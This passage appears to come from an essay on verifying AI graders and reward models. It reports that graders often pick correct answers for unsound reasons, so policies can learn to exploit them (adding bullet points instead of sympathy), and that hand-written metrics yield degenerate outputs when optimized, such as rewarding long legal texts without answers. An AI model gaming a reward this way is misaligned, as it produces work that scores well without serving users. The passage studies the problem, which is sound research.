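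Lai and colleagues suspected that the worse grader often made the right choice for the wrong reason. In their illustration, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. The grader correctly picks the sympathetic reply over a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained with this grader could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. On the same benchmark, 59% of the worse grader's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the better one.

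Ordinary training can make this worse. When Lai and colleagues trained a grader with 14 billion parameters only to make correct choices, its share of unsound reasons on that benchmark rose from 40% to 47%. When they also required its reasoning to match a reference explanation, the share fell to 29%, and policies trained by the resulting graders did better. The reference explanations are the weak point because another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote them and judged whether the graders' reasons matched them. Any blind spots it has would affect both the training and the test.

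Ulurmak and Kurban warn that using models to evaluate models adds uncertainty unless something ties the results to human judgement or to success at the task. AI graders have become more useful, but a chain of them needs at least one check that doesn't depend on another model's opinion. Tests can provide that check for a program, and a proof checker can for a proof, but people still have to judge advice to an upset user.

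### Checks that written objectives needed

Hand-written objectives also needed checking, so learned rewards did not create that problem. Leike and colleagues point to standard formulas for scoring translations and computer-generated images, which give degenerate results when a system optimizes them directly. People could read every term of these formulas, just as they could read the cauldron robot's one-line utility function, and still not foresee what would score highest. Sahoo and Shenk had to train a model on their formula for legal answers to discover that it rewarded long texts without an answer.

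The theoretical literature could put off much of this checking because nobody had to run the systems it described. Developers who use reward models have to do it sooner, because they have thousands of outputs to examine and trained policies that fail in visible ways. In that sense, learning mostly revealed a burden that already existed. It also made part of the work easier, because a person can judge which of two backflips is better without knowing how to define a backflip.

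Learning did add some work. A reward model can inherit preferences from pretraining that nobody knows to look for, whereas the author of a formula knows which terms it contains. What the policy pursues also has to be checked separately. The cauldron robot didn't need that check because it used its utility function directly to choose its actions.
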